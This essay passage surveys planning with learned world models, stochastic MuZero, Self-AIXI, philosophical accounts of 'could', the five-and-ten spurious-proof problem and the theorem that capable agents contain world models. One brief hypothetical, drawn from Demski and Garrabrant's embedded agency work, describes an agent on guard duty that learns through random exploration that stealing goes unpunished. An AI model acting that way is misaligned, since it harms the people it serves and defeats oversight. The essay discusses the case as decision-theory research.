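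How can that be true if conditioning on a return of 10 is a disaster? The return of 10 was a poor stand-in for the average return. Russo describes a faithful one: rescale returns to run from 0 to 1, and label each episode a success with that probability. For A and B this means that −5 becomes 0, 10 becomes 1 and 6 becomes 11/15. A then succeeds 10% of the time and B 73% of the time, and conditioning on success gives

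P(A | success) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.733) = 0.12.

The agent now plays B in 88% of cases and earns 4.86 on average. Repeating the procedure pushes it further towards B.

Developers more often count every episode above some threshold as a success, and this can work even better. With a threshold of 5, the agent plays B 91% of the time. With a threshold of 7, it always plays A. Russo found the same pattern in an example with a hundred slot machines, where one had a reliably high payout and the rest were mediocre and erratic. Raising the threshold helped at first, but raising it further made results worse than not conditioning at all, because the payouts that cleared it came from the erratic machines.

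Planning as inference, in which the planner conditions on success, is optimistic in the same way. In the exact version, which Sergey Levine set out in a 2018 tutorial and Russo summarises, the probability of an episode is proportional to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. The exponential reweights chance outcomes in the environment as well as the agent's actions. In our example, A gets a weight of 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 2,203 and B gets a weight of e⁶ ≈ 403, so the calculation favours A by more than five to one. Practical algorithms avoid this by holding the dynamics fixed and varying only the policy, so they again average over the outcomes at chance nodes.

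### Models that leave chance out

A network trained with squared error to predict a single next state minimizes its error by predicting the average of the possible states. The average may be a state that can't occur, such as a bear that is half teddy and half grizzly. A network that predicts only the most likely state omits less likely outcomes. It correctly predicts that A, which usually loses, will lose. But if an action goes well nineteen times in twenty and breaks the robot the other time, the broken robot never appears in the network's rollouts.

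MuZero avoids the worst of this problem because it predicts rewards and values and doesn't have to generate an image of the bear. Its prediction for a single action can be correct on average, with 0.5 for going into the forest and choosing well there. Errors arise with the second action, because the original MuZero computes one latent state from the starting position and the actions so far, without any information about which bear turned up. Rezende and colleagues worked out what such a model learns. Suppose that in its past visits the agent made the right choice 90% of the time. Then 90% of its recorded hugs went to teddy bears, and the model predicts 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 for "forest, then hug". This is higher than the 0.6 for staying at home, so the planner sends the agent into the forest, where it can get at most 0.5 on average.

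The bear is a confounder because it influenced both the hug and the reward. Online learners that see the confounder and gather all their own data, as this agent did, are usually protected from confounding, but the model lost that protection by skipping the state in between. As a result, the better the agent has behaved in the past, the more the model overestimates the reward for hugging.

In their experiments, a planner that searched three or more levels deep with such a model consistently chose the forest. MuZero's own search did better than the theory suggests because it averages over the whole tree, including the correct estimate for the first action, and spends little effort on moves to which its policy network assigns low probability. Rezende and colleagues corrected the model by adding a chance node for the action the agent intended to take, recorded before any random exploration. If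 the agent usually intends to hug teddies, the intended action can stand in for the bear, and it is much easier to predict than a full image. With the corrected model, the agent stayed at home. It also scored visibly higher than with the uncorrected model in a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts.

Stochastic MuZero, published in 2022, includes chance in the search tree. One of its creators describes the design in a blog post (Schrittwieser (2022), *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*). The model splits each step in two. The action leads to an "afterstate", such as the backgammon board after a player has moved and before the next dice roll, and a chance outcome then leads to the next state. The tree therefore alternates between choice nodes, where the search favours promising actions, and chance nodes, where it samples outcomes in proportion to their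 predicted probability, however good or bad they are. The model isn't given the possible chance outcomes. During training, a separate network assigns what happened next to one of a limited set of codes, which the model learns to predict.

These codes are some of the best evidence that a learned model can represent random events as random. In backgammon the model learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, where nothing is random, it used only one outcome and played as well as the original MuZero. In the full game of 2048 it strongly outperformed the original. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts the model's average score at about 510,000 points, comparable to other learning programs, and Schrittwieser notes that the best earlier programs had been given the exact rules. In backgammon the model beat the top setting of GNU Backgammon, a standard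 program, while searching far fewer positions.

A learned chance node can also represent another player. In chess, *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* treats the opponent's reply as one of several coded responses by the environment. Its planner clearly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on the same kind of fixed records.

Models can apparently estimate values without representing chance. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that deterministic models can be enough for accurate values. They still found an advantage in stochastic models after correcting a flaw in MuZero-style training, whose way of scoring these models doesn't always lead to the right one.

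Dreamer handles chance by sampling its latent state at random, without building a tree. Repeated rollouts of the same action therefore spread over the possible outcomes, and training averages over them. DreamerV3's results show that this approach works on a wide range of tasks, but they don't isolate how much the random sampling contributes.

A planner that samples outcomes can also end up counting on luck. Suppose it simulates A and B fifty times each, drawing one outcome per simulation, and keeps the five best rollouts. About five of the simulations of A will return 10, so the planner will keep those and discard B. To avoid this, it has to average several draws for each course of action before comparing them.

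### Should a planner count on itself?

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over how to treat an agent's own later choices, mostly through one example. Holly Goldman introduced it in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in an influential 1986 paper. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, somebody else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If she agrees and then writes nothing, the student gets no job. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees, she will put it off and never do it.

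Let's give the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she can take. They treat her later decision as a choice node in the tree, so agreeing is worth max(10, 0) = 10. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because if she agreed, she would not actually write the comments. They treat the later decision as a forecast node, so agreeing is worth 0. Both sides accept that she can write the comments, but they disagree about whether this makes "agree and write" one of her options today.

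The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst outcome, however bad that outcome is. Possibilists reply that the professor has a second, conditional duty to decline, given that she won't write the comments. Actualism seems too lenient, since the professor escapes a duty merely by being unreliable. It also has alarming implications for wicked people. Actualists have to say that if a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, he ought to kill one today, even though he could kill nobody.

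Jackson and Pargetter, actualists of an unusual kind, said that if we compare whole courses of action, the professor ought to agree and write, but if we compare only what she can do right now, she ought to decline. This means giving up the principle that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them. Others, called securitists, count the later act as an option today if and only if forming an intention now would secure it.

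I think actualism is the better view for a machine that picks actions by their predicted results, whatever the right account of duty. There is no one to blame or excuse, and an accurate prediction of an action's result has to include what the machine will go on to do. The securitist's test is still useful to an engineer because it distinguishes a controller that commits to its whole plan, and so secures the later steps, from one that replans at each step.

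Suppose a Sokoban player can win by a route that needs five exact pushes in a row, where any wrong push leaves a box permanently stuck. A planner that treats every later move as a choice node gives this route a value of 1. If the player's later searches find each correct push only 80% of the time, the true chance of winning is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and another route with a 50% chance is better.

### Agents that predict their own actions

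AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is a possibilist in this sense. It weighs every computable environment and plans as though it will choose optimally at every later step. In 2023 Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that maximises only over its present action. It treats its later actions as forecast nodes, using a prediction π̂ that it learns by observing its own behaviour and updating a mixture of candidate policies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this arguably describes human planning too, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

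At each step, Self-AIXI picks the best action given its forecast of its own behaviour, so it tends to behave a little better than predicted, and the improved behaviour feeds into the next forecast. Catt and colleagues argued that in the long run it comes to act like AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that this requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the candidates it considers. That is awkward to arrange because the policy is defined in terms of the mixture that has to contain it, but both of these 2025 papers show ways to do it.

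*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) argues that the original proof rests on unjustified assumptions, and gets a similar result by having the agent occasionally take a random action. A mechanical Professor Procrastinate shows why random actions could matter. Suppose the machine predicts that, if it agreed, it would write the comments with probability 0.3. Agreeing then scores 3 and declining scores 5, so it declines. The prediction is false, because once it had agreed, writing would have scored 10 and not writing 0, so it would have written the comments. But as long as the machine keeps declining, it may never collect the evidence that would correct the prediction.

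Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found the same sort of misplaced pessimism in predictors conditioned on success. In their example, a player lays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. After a first diamond, these players win only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of winning games start with a heart. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time.

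Yet if this model started with a diamond, it would win every time, because only diamonds are consistent with winning after that. It chooses its first card as if a less competent player would choose the rest. More data of the same kind won't help, since the model already predicts its training data perfectly.

Training the model on its own winning games helps. In the card game, the share of first diamonds rises from a third to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths, as the clumsy players drop out of the data. Douglas and colleagues proved that in any finite problem of this type, repeating the process leads to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability. The proof assumes exact conditioning. With limited data, a useful action can disappear from the records before its value becomes clear, and Russo warns that progress could then stall.

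They tested it on noughts and crosses, using a small network trained on all 255,168 possible games and playing it against an opponent that moved at random. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the network averaged 0.57 when moving first. Conditioning on a win raised this to 0.71, and two rounds of training on its own games raised it to 0.83. Their measure of the mismatch between the conditioned and unconditioned model didn't fall steadily along the way, though the theory guarantees a steady fall only in the limit.

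Their other experiment, a padlock game, concerns self-delusion. The lock has 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings are the same in every game and five change at random, but the recorded experts always know all 15. A model trained on the experts learns the ten fixed settings and has to guess the rest. It then predicts that the lock is open, because the lock always opened after an expert had finished. Training on its own attempts, including the failures, cut the measured error in these predictions from 1.39 to 0.18. This training could teach the model that its guesses might be wrong, but not what the random settings were, so it found the right combination about as often as before, in 17% of cases compared with 16%.

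## What it means that an agent could act otherwise

Both sides in the dispute over Professor Procrastinate accept that she can write the comments, although she never will. A sceptic could refuse to grant even that, and the refusal seems more reasonable when the agent is a machine. Take a Sokoban program that always makes the same move from the same position, and suppose it is about to push a box left. Its world model also predicts where the box would go if the player pushed it up. The sceptic objects:

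1. The agent is a deterministic program.
2. So only one action is possible for it in this position.
3. So a model that shows several actions as open is false.

The premise about determinism is roughly true of software. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Why Free Will Is Real* calls a world deterministic if a complete microphysical description of its past, together with the laws of nature, entails its whole future. A program is similar, since its code, stored numbers and inputs entail its output. Many planners draw random numbers, as RoboJEPA's does, but these usually come from a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. Real chance wouldn't help much. If radioactive decay determined the direction of each push, both directions might be physically possible, but the program would have less control over the box.

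The last step of the argument is weaker than it looks. The model's prediction is a conditional, that if the player pushes up, the box ends up on this square, so a push to the left doesn't make it false. A model that gave the upward push a 30% chance would be wrong about a program that never makes it, but a transition function doesn't assign probabilities to actions. However, it isn't obvious what makes a conditional true when its "if" part can't happen, and this becomes a serious problem for an agent that can reason about its own code.

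That leaves the step from "deterministic" to "only one action is possible", which depends on what "possible" means.

### Could as reachability

In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) uses a simple planning program to explain what it means that an agent could act otherwise. The program keeps a collection of states labeled reachable, which at first holds only the starting state. It applies the available actions to these states, adds the resulting states to the collection, and stops when it finds the goal. Any state that an action leads to from a reachable state is also reachable, so somebody who can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, can get from San Jose to Berkeley. The program must treat the actions themselves as reachable from the outset, or it could not add any new states. According to Yudkowsky, the feeling that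 we could do something is what it is like to have a planning process of this kind label it reachable.

The label is compatible with determinism. A program that picks the best of several moves has to work out where each would lead before returning one. It can't skip straight to the move it was always going to make, because only the comparison determines which move that is. Yudkowsky accepts that a man with no wish to die could jump off a cliff, in the sense that he would jump if he chose to, even though it may be physically impossible that he will. In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky added that being deterministic doesn't make a choice an illusion, just as it doesn't make a calculator's addition one.

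"Could" can also mean only that something has some probability of happening. "I could have a heart attack at any time" is true of many people who can't have one at will. In a planner's tree, the heart attack belongs at a chance node and the jump at a choice node.

A planner labels states as reachable based on what it has found, so its labels may not match what is actually reachable in the environment. A model trained without examples of boxes stuck in corners may label the solved puzzle reachable when it no longer is. A planner can also remove labels by reasoning, without any search. Yudkowsky gives the example of covering a 24-cell board with 12 dominoes. If we colour the cells so that every domino must cover one grey and one yellow cell, a board with unequal numbers of the two colours can't be covered. A Sokoban program can discard whole branches in the same way, using the rule that boxes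 never leave corners.

A commenter called poke objected that this account makes it too easy to call something possible. Somebody ignorant of astronomy might think Mars could be anywhere on its orbit. After learning celestial mechanics, they could still insist that Mars could be anywhere if it wanted to, but this would mean only that a different Mars would be somewhere else. The objection fails for the program because the program, unlike Mars, has a step at which predicted outcomes determine its action. If we give it a different goal, the same model and the same search produce a different push.

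Gary Drescher, in *Good and Real*, also builds choice out of mechanical parts, but he emphasizes the conditional, meaning what would happen if the agent took a given action. In a talk on the same ideas, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he describes a creature in a simulated world whose program fixes everything that happens. There is fruit on one side of the creature and a cliff on the other. The creature works out what would happen if it moved each way, and it moves towards the fruit. Although it never goes near the cliff, the cliff is part of the explanation, because the creature stays away by predicting a fall. On this view, choice requires a correct relation between actions and outcomes, whether or not physics allows several futures.

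Drescher doubts that an agent has to cause something to have a choice about it. In his example, a state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics, applied to that state, imply that his right hand is raised a billion years later. If he raises his right hand now, then in a deterministic universe the state a billion years ago had P. Raising his hand doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but he argues that he has as much choice about whether that state had P as about whether he raises his hand.

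In Newcomb's problem, an agent's payoff depends on how it evaluates the actions it could take. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already simulated the agent and put in the million only if the simulated agent took the opaque box alone. An intervention on the agent's action does not change the contents, so a planner that relies on do(a) takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Drescher recommends taking only the opaque box because, if the agent were to do so, the million would be there. He admits that he has no complete theory of the conditional that would justify this choice.

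### Open as far as the agent can tell

Philosophers of deliberation look for openness in what the agent knows or has settled. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, imagines a hiker at a fork in a path. Asked whether he can take either branch, the hiker says yes, depending on which he chooses, and adds that as far as he can tell it's up to him. According to Kapitan, the hiker presumes that he would take the left path if and only if he chose to, and that nothing he believes settles whether he will take it.

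The second presumption can be stated exactly in terms of contingency. A statement is contingent relative to a set of statements S if neither it nor its negation follows from S. The sceptic who says that only one action is possible and the hiker who says that both paths are open can both be right, because they use different sets. The sceptic's set contains every past fact and the laws of nature, while the hiker's contains only what he takes himself to believe.

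The first presumption isn't enough. Nadia is in an ice cream shop and knows she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes it, knows it gives her a rash, and believes these facts will cause her not to choose it, so she doesn't deliberate about it. The second presumption concerns only what the deliberator has in mind at the time. Mr Hawkins decides at ten o'clock to take his son bowling at three, forgets, and at two starts to wonder whether to play golf. His stored beliefs rule golf out, but he is still deliberating. Similarly, a program could keep yesterday's plan in a file that today's search never reads.

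Richard Taylor, Hector-Neri Castañeda and Peter van Inwagen hold the rival view that deliberating means assuming that nothing yet determines the choice. Van Inwagen concluded that people who reject free will contradict themselves with every deliberate act. Kapitan replies that this confuses lacking a belief with believing the opposite. A deliberator must not yet believe that something settles the left path, but needn't believe that nothing does. A determinist believes that earlier events fix whatever he will do, without believing that they have fixed the left path in particular. Kapitan also cites determinists who deliberate and deny believing in undetermined choices, though he admits that such denials prove little.

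Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, goes further, arguing that agents should not assign probabilities to the options they are deciding between. Suppose an agent prefers a to b, and somebody offers it a bet that pays 10 if it does a. The agent should pay any price up to 10, because it can accept the bet and then do a. If fair prices measure belief, the agent is certain that it will do a. Then b is no longer a serious possibility, and a is the only option left. Principles of choice would never have anything to rule out, so Levi rejects the probabilities in order to keep the principles.

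Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects this and many other arguments for the same thesis, and suggests several uses for such probabilities. MuZero seems to put them to use. The policy network that guides its search learns to predict the moves the search will choose, so MuZero predicts its own choice while making it. The search can still choose a move to which the network gave a low probability. Levi could fairly answer that these probabilities aren't betting rates and don't enter into the value of the moves being compared, but they are still useful to deliberation because they guide the search. Self-AIXI stays closer to Levi's rule, since it predicts its later actions but chooses the present one by maximising value.

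*Prediction and Decision* (2026) explains why predicting one's own action and deciding what to do might be hard to combine. The questions "what will I do?" and "what shall I do?" can have the same answer, but evidence about one's habits bears on the first, while the merits of the action bear on the second.

Jenann Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, thinks that openness is more than missing information. If a computer is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no", whatever it displays will be wrong, although any other computer could answer correctly. The first computer lacks no information, but its answer changes the fact that the answer is about. Ismael calls this interference. An agent that uses predictions to guide its behaviour is in a similar position with its own future, because it can take any forecast of what it will do as a reason to do something else.

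Her best example is chess. Both players see the whole board and know the rules, but each still has to predict the other's moves and choose their own. Two planners with identical world models, playing opposite sides, should therefore draw different trees from the same position, because each treats its own moves as choices and its opponent's moves as predictions.

Ismael assumes classical, deterministic laws throughout, which invites the objection that she seems to move from an unstable appearance to an unstable fact. In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2024) answers that an agent's representations are part of the world and help to produce its future, so nobody can remove them and be left with a finished world. This seems right about what the agent can settle in advance, but it doesn't give a deterministic universe a second possible future.

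The claim that an agent can't know its choice in advance has limits. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* offers a general proof that no subroutine can always reveal a program's choice ahead of time, since someone could write the program to call the subroutine and do the opposite. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes a related claim about free agents who leave nothing to chance. But as a commenter on the first post pointed out, its proof shows only that no method works for every program. The post's author no longer endorses it. Many particular programs are easy to predict. An engineer can copy our Sokoban program, run the copy overnight and know by morning that the program will push left. The upward push is then closed relative to what the engineer knows, but it stays open relative to what the program has worked out until its search ends.

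According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, philosophers have used such accounts both to argue that the agent is free and to explain only why it would seem free. Planning requires only what both uses agree on, that several actions are unsettled for the planner while it compares them.

### Several futures in the world itself

Some philosophers want more than this. In September 1958 Saul Kripke wrote to the logician Arthur Prior and suggested that time might have the structure of a tree. Prior developed the idea during the 1960s, and Richmond Thomason and Nuel Belnap later built on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) sets out the standard version, in which the nodes are moments, or instantaneous slices of the whole universe, and a history is a complete path through the tree. Histories can split towards the future but never towards the past, so if m₁ and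 m₂ both come before m, either they are the same moment or one comes before the other. An event is historically possible at a moment if it lies on some history through that moment.

Such possibilities can disappear as time passes. Once you have begun to read an article, you can still stop, but it's no longer possible in this sense that you never started. Belnap insisted that the branches are objective and don't depend on what anyone knows. For Thomason, a statement about the future is true now only if it comes true on every history through the present moment, so "the program will push left" is neither true nor false while the program could still push either way. Others accept the tree but hold that only one of its histories is actual.

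A deterministic universe has a single history, so the sceptic is right that determinism leaves an agent only one possible action, in this sense of "possible". Prior could avoid this conclusion only because he rejected determinism. Many branching-time theorists appeal to quantum mechanics, but that doesn't settle the question, because the many-worlds interpretation is deterministic at the fundamental level and philosophers disagree about whether quantum indeterminacy gives the world several futures.

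Even if the future is objectively open, the possible futures may not match the agent's list of actions. Engineers design computer chips so that small physical fluctuations don't affect the result. The universe might split into countless histories over the next second, and our Sokoban program could still push left in every one where the chip works properly. It would push up only in histories where something had broken.

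### What each view asks of a world model

If "could" means reachability, the model must take an action as input and predict the right result, even for actions the planner won't choose. We can test this by taking over the controls, pushing the box up and seeing where it goes. If the prediction was right, the label was right too, even though the program would never have made the push itself.

Kapitan's presumptions place requirements on the rest of the system. Nothing the search uses may already settle which action is chosen, and the machine must carry out the action it chooses. A robot with a jammed gripper fails the second requirement however good its model is. Drescher's conditional requires more of the model itself, which must be accurate about environments that contain predictions or copies of the agent.

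Branches in a standard branching-time tree never rejoin, but in planners' models they usually can. In Sokoban, for example, two different orders of pushes often lead to the same position, and a sensible program stores that position once. Belnap and his co-authors objected only to joins between particular events, not to joins between repeatable states. To turn a planner's graph into a branching-time tree, we would have to give every position a separate node for each way of reaching it. No action in such a tree can be undone, because no moment occurs twice. A push on open floor counts as reversible only because positions can recur.

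An agent's behaviour can't prove that its futures are objectively open. Suppose two Sokoban machines have the same model and the same search, but break ties between equally good moves differently. One uses a radioactive source, and the other reads digits recorded from such a source last year. If radioactive decay is truly undetermined, the first machine has two objectively possible futures at each tie and the second has one. No record of their games, however long, would show this difference. Resetting both machines would expose the stored digits, because the second machine would repeat its moves. But if the first machine's moves varied, they might still be determined by something that affects the source and that the reset didn't restore. A world model trained on either machine's games would learn the same probabilities. So even if the branching-time view is right as metaphysics, it gives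 an engineer nothing to build or test that the other views leave out.

### The five-and-ten problem

So far, the agent's model has not included its own decision. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask what happens when an agent treats itself as part of the world. In their example, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program, A, and the program of its small universe, U, which pays out whatever A takes.

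The agent A searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the 5, even though the 10 is the default and is worth more.

Let P be the statement

(if A = 5 then U = 5) and (if A = 10 then U = 0).

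The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search will find it.
2. P promises 5 for taking the 5 and 0 for taking the 10, so the agent takes the 5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
4. The second half is true as well. In ordinary logic "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, and here "A = 10" is false.
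5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. All this follows from the source code of A and U, so the agent's own proof system can establish it. The system proves "if P is provable, then P".
7. Löb's theorem, from 1955, holds that any system of this kind that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.
8. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that P is true whenever it is provable, then P is provable. In symbols, with □ for "is provable", the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P. This is surprising because steps 1 to 5 only show what would follow if P had a proof, and one would expect to need some further reason to think that it has one.

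The agent makes no logical error, and everything it has proved is true. It takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 would get it nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't remove it, and the agent never gets the evidence that might remove it because it never takes the 10.

The worry about the sceptic's last step is justified here. A world model that is a function from actions to states gives the same output for taking the 10 whether or not anyone takes it. But if the model is a set of statements that includes the agent's own behaviour, every conditional about an action the agent doesn't take has a false "if" part, so it can have any "then" part and still be true.

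Probabilities don't avoid the problem. If the agent is certain that it won't take the 10, then

P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10) = 0/0.

Trained world models have a milder version of this problem. When an action is missing from their logs, such as the push into a bare corner, the recorded frequency of each outcome is also 0/0.

A little uncertainty about one's own actions makes the fraction well defined, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It predicts that going right would be followed by the disasters a damaged machine would suffer, so it goes left, even though the right path might be good.

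A designer can also force the agent to try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that the agent often learns realistic expectations this way, but the results of acting at random can differ from those of acting on policy. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. Stealing at random once in a thousand shifts might go unpunished, and the agent would then learn from its experiments that stealing is profitable. But an interviewer who saw a settled policy of stealing in the code would not hire the agent.

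### An agent that acts on proofs and gets it right

A small change to the search rule fixes the five-and-ten problem. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, cousin_it describes a program, agent(), that runs inside a larger program, world(), which returns a payoff. The agent can read the source code of both. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U". Only after finishing the search does it perform the action with the largest U it found.

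In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking the opaque box and action 2 be taking both. The agent easily proves that action 1 implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 1,000, so it performs action 1. Action 2 is now logically impossible for it, which makes the statement "action 2 implies a payoff of a billion" vacuously true. Why doesn't the agent also find a proof of that statement?

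Suppose the agent proved that if it performs action 2, world() returns a billion. A billion is the largest number on its list, so it would perform action 2. But world() returns 1,000 for action 2, so the proved statement would be false. As long as the proof system is consistent, no such proof exists. The same reasoning rules out a proof of any other inflated payoff that the agent would act on.

An agent following the same rule takes the $10. It proves from the code of U that taking the $10 implies 10, and a proof that it implies 0 wouldn't change its choice, because the agent goes by the highest figure. It would take the $5 only if it had a proof that doing so brings more than 10, but it would then get 5, so its proof system would be inconsistent. The agent in the earlier version went wrong because it acted on any proof that favoured the $5 without checking what else it could prove about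 the $10.

An outside observer who follows this reasoning can conclude that the agent won't perform action 2. The agent can't complete the same argument because it would need to know that no further proofs exist. That follows only if its proof system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So the agent compares alternatives without discovering that all but one are impossible. For cousin_it, this is a workable notion of "could" in a fully deterministic world, but only for an agent's questions about itself. The method fails when one agent uses it to reason about another.

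The method also depends on finding the genuine proofs within the length limit. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that searches short proofs first and acts on what it finds. In the original problem, it takes the 10. If we rewrite U so that it behaves the same but is much harder to analyse, the genuine proof becomes long while the spurious one stays short, and the agent takes the 5 again.

Replacing proofs with probabilities removes the protection. A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* describes a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The agent is advised that action 1 almost certainly implies a payoff of 1, and action 2 a payoff of 5, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Both pieces of advice were true, the first only because the agent never took action 1. True advice can therefore lead the agent to a much worse action, and nobody can judge such advice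 by checking it against what happened. The same holds for any world model whose developers score it only on actions that the agent took.

Researchers have tried several fixes. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes it, so a consistent system can't contain such a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, the code of U already shows that taking the 10 implies a payoff of 10. A spurious proof that it implies a payoff of 0 would therefore also prove that the agent won't take the 10, so the rule excludes that proof too. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* finds the same failure in agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and learn from experience, and treats random exploration as their version of the chicken rule. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests that the agent should reason about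 a specially constructed substitute for itself, but the author hadn't checked the idea in a theorem prover. Garrabrant conjectured that proof length might distinguish genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where this gives the wrong answer.

There is still no general account of what would follow if an agent did something that its own code rules out. Demski and Garrabrant use the choice between $5 and $10 to show that this gap in the theory remains even when the agent knows everything and only has to pick the larger sum. They don't expect future machines to have trouble with that choice. People make it easily. Someone sure of taking the $10 may think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", and this absurd prediction does no harm because it leads to the right choice. Nobody has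 yet explained what keeps people from getting stuck with a similar prediction that favors the $5.

### Keeping the planner outside its model

Most planners with learned models don't have this problem. In a model like RoboJEPA, the action is an input, and the model contains no statement about which action the planner will choose. To evaluate taking the $10, the planner calls the function with 10 and gets back 10, which contradicts nothing in the model. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. They compare them to a person playing a video game, who can influence the game only through the controller and isn't part of the game world.

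A simpler method is to replace the agent in world() with a constant, run the program for each constant, and pick the constant with the best result. A commenter asked cousin_it what the search for proofs adds to this method. Cousin_it replied that it adds little, except that an agent searching for proofs can notice when the world contains another program that must return the same answer as its own.

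That exception is the first cost of staying outside. In Newcomb's problem the predictor runs a copy of the agent. A dualistic planner varies its own action and holds the copy's action fixed, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, and it ends up with $1,000 where the agent that searches for proofs gets the million. Drescher gives a case that needs no perfect predictor. Two players each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $100 and the other player nothing. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, defecting earns

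100p + (1 − p) = 99p + 1,

which is always a dollar more than the 99p from cooperating. Two copies of the same dualistic planner therefore both defect and get a dollar each. Whether they ought to reason differently is one of the oldest disputes in decision theory. But a model that treats the other machine's action as independent makes a false prediction here, since the two machines can't in fact act differently.

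The second problem concerns the agent's body. AIXI is dualistic, meaning that it treats the agent as separate from an environment that can't harm it. It therefore can't represent an action that damages the machine it runs on, and it has to be larger than any environment it models. Learned models tend to inherit the omission from their data, because every step in a robot's log includes an action that a working robot performed. If a robot plans to drive through deep water, its model may predict the splash and the darkened camera image quite well. But the planner will keep feeding actions into the rollout after the water has reached the computer, so it will compare futures that wrongly assume it can still choose actions.

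## The proof that capable agents encode a model of their environment

Nearly every planner described so far has a world model because engineers gave it one. Many other capable agents are built without one. A single network takes in the situation and the goal and outputs an action, and no part of it is designed to predict the result. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that agents like this could produce all intelligent behaviour, since the world is its own best model. If he was right, an agent could be very capable without carrying any information about the actions it doesn't take.

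*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for one broad class of agents, anyone who can ask an agent for its first move under various goals can work out the transition function from the answers, even for actions the agent never performs. This is the strongest general argument that capable agents carry information about alternatives, because it assumes nothing about how they were built or trained. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about agents that keep doing well when their environment changes. The 2025 theorem keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal.

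### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to communicating environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent sees the full state and is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

A simple goal specifies some states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into a sequence, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then switch on the dishwasher at the next step". The depth n of a sequence is the number of simple goals in it. A goal can also consist of alternative sequences, where completing any one achieves the goal, and its depth is then that of the longest sequence.

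The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. If the best agent achieves a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. It must reach at least 90% of the best agent's probability on every goal up to depth n.

Theorem 1 states that the policy of any such agent, with n greater than 1, determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with

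|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the goals get longer or the agent gets more reliable. Even an agent that fails most of the time determines an accurate model if its goals are long enough. If nothing in the environment is random, every transition probability P is 0 or 1 and the error bound is zero. So an agent that meets the conditions in a Sokoban warehouse without boxes fully determines the map.

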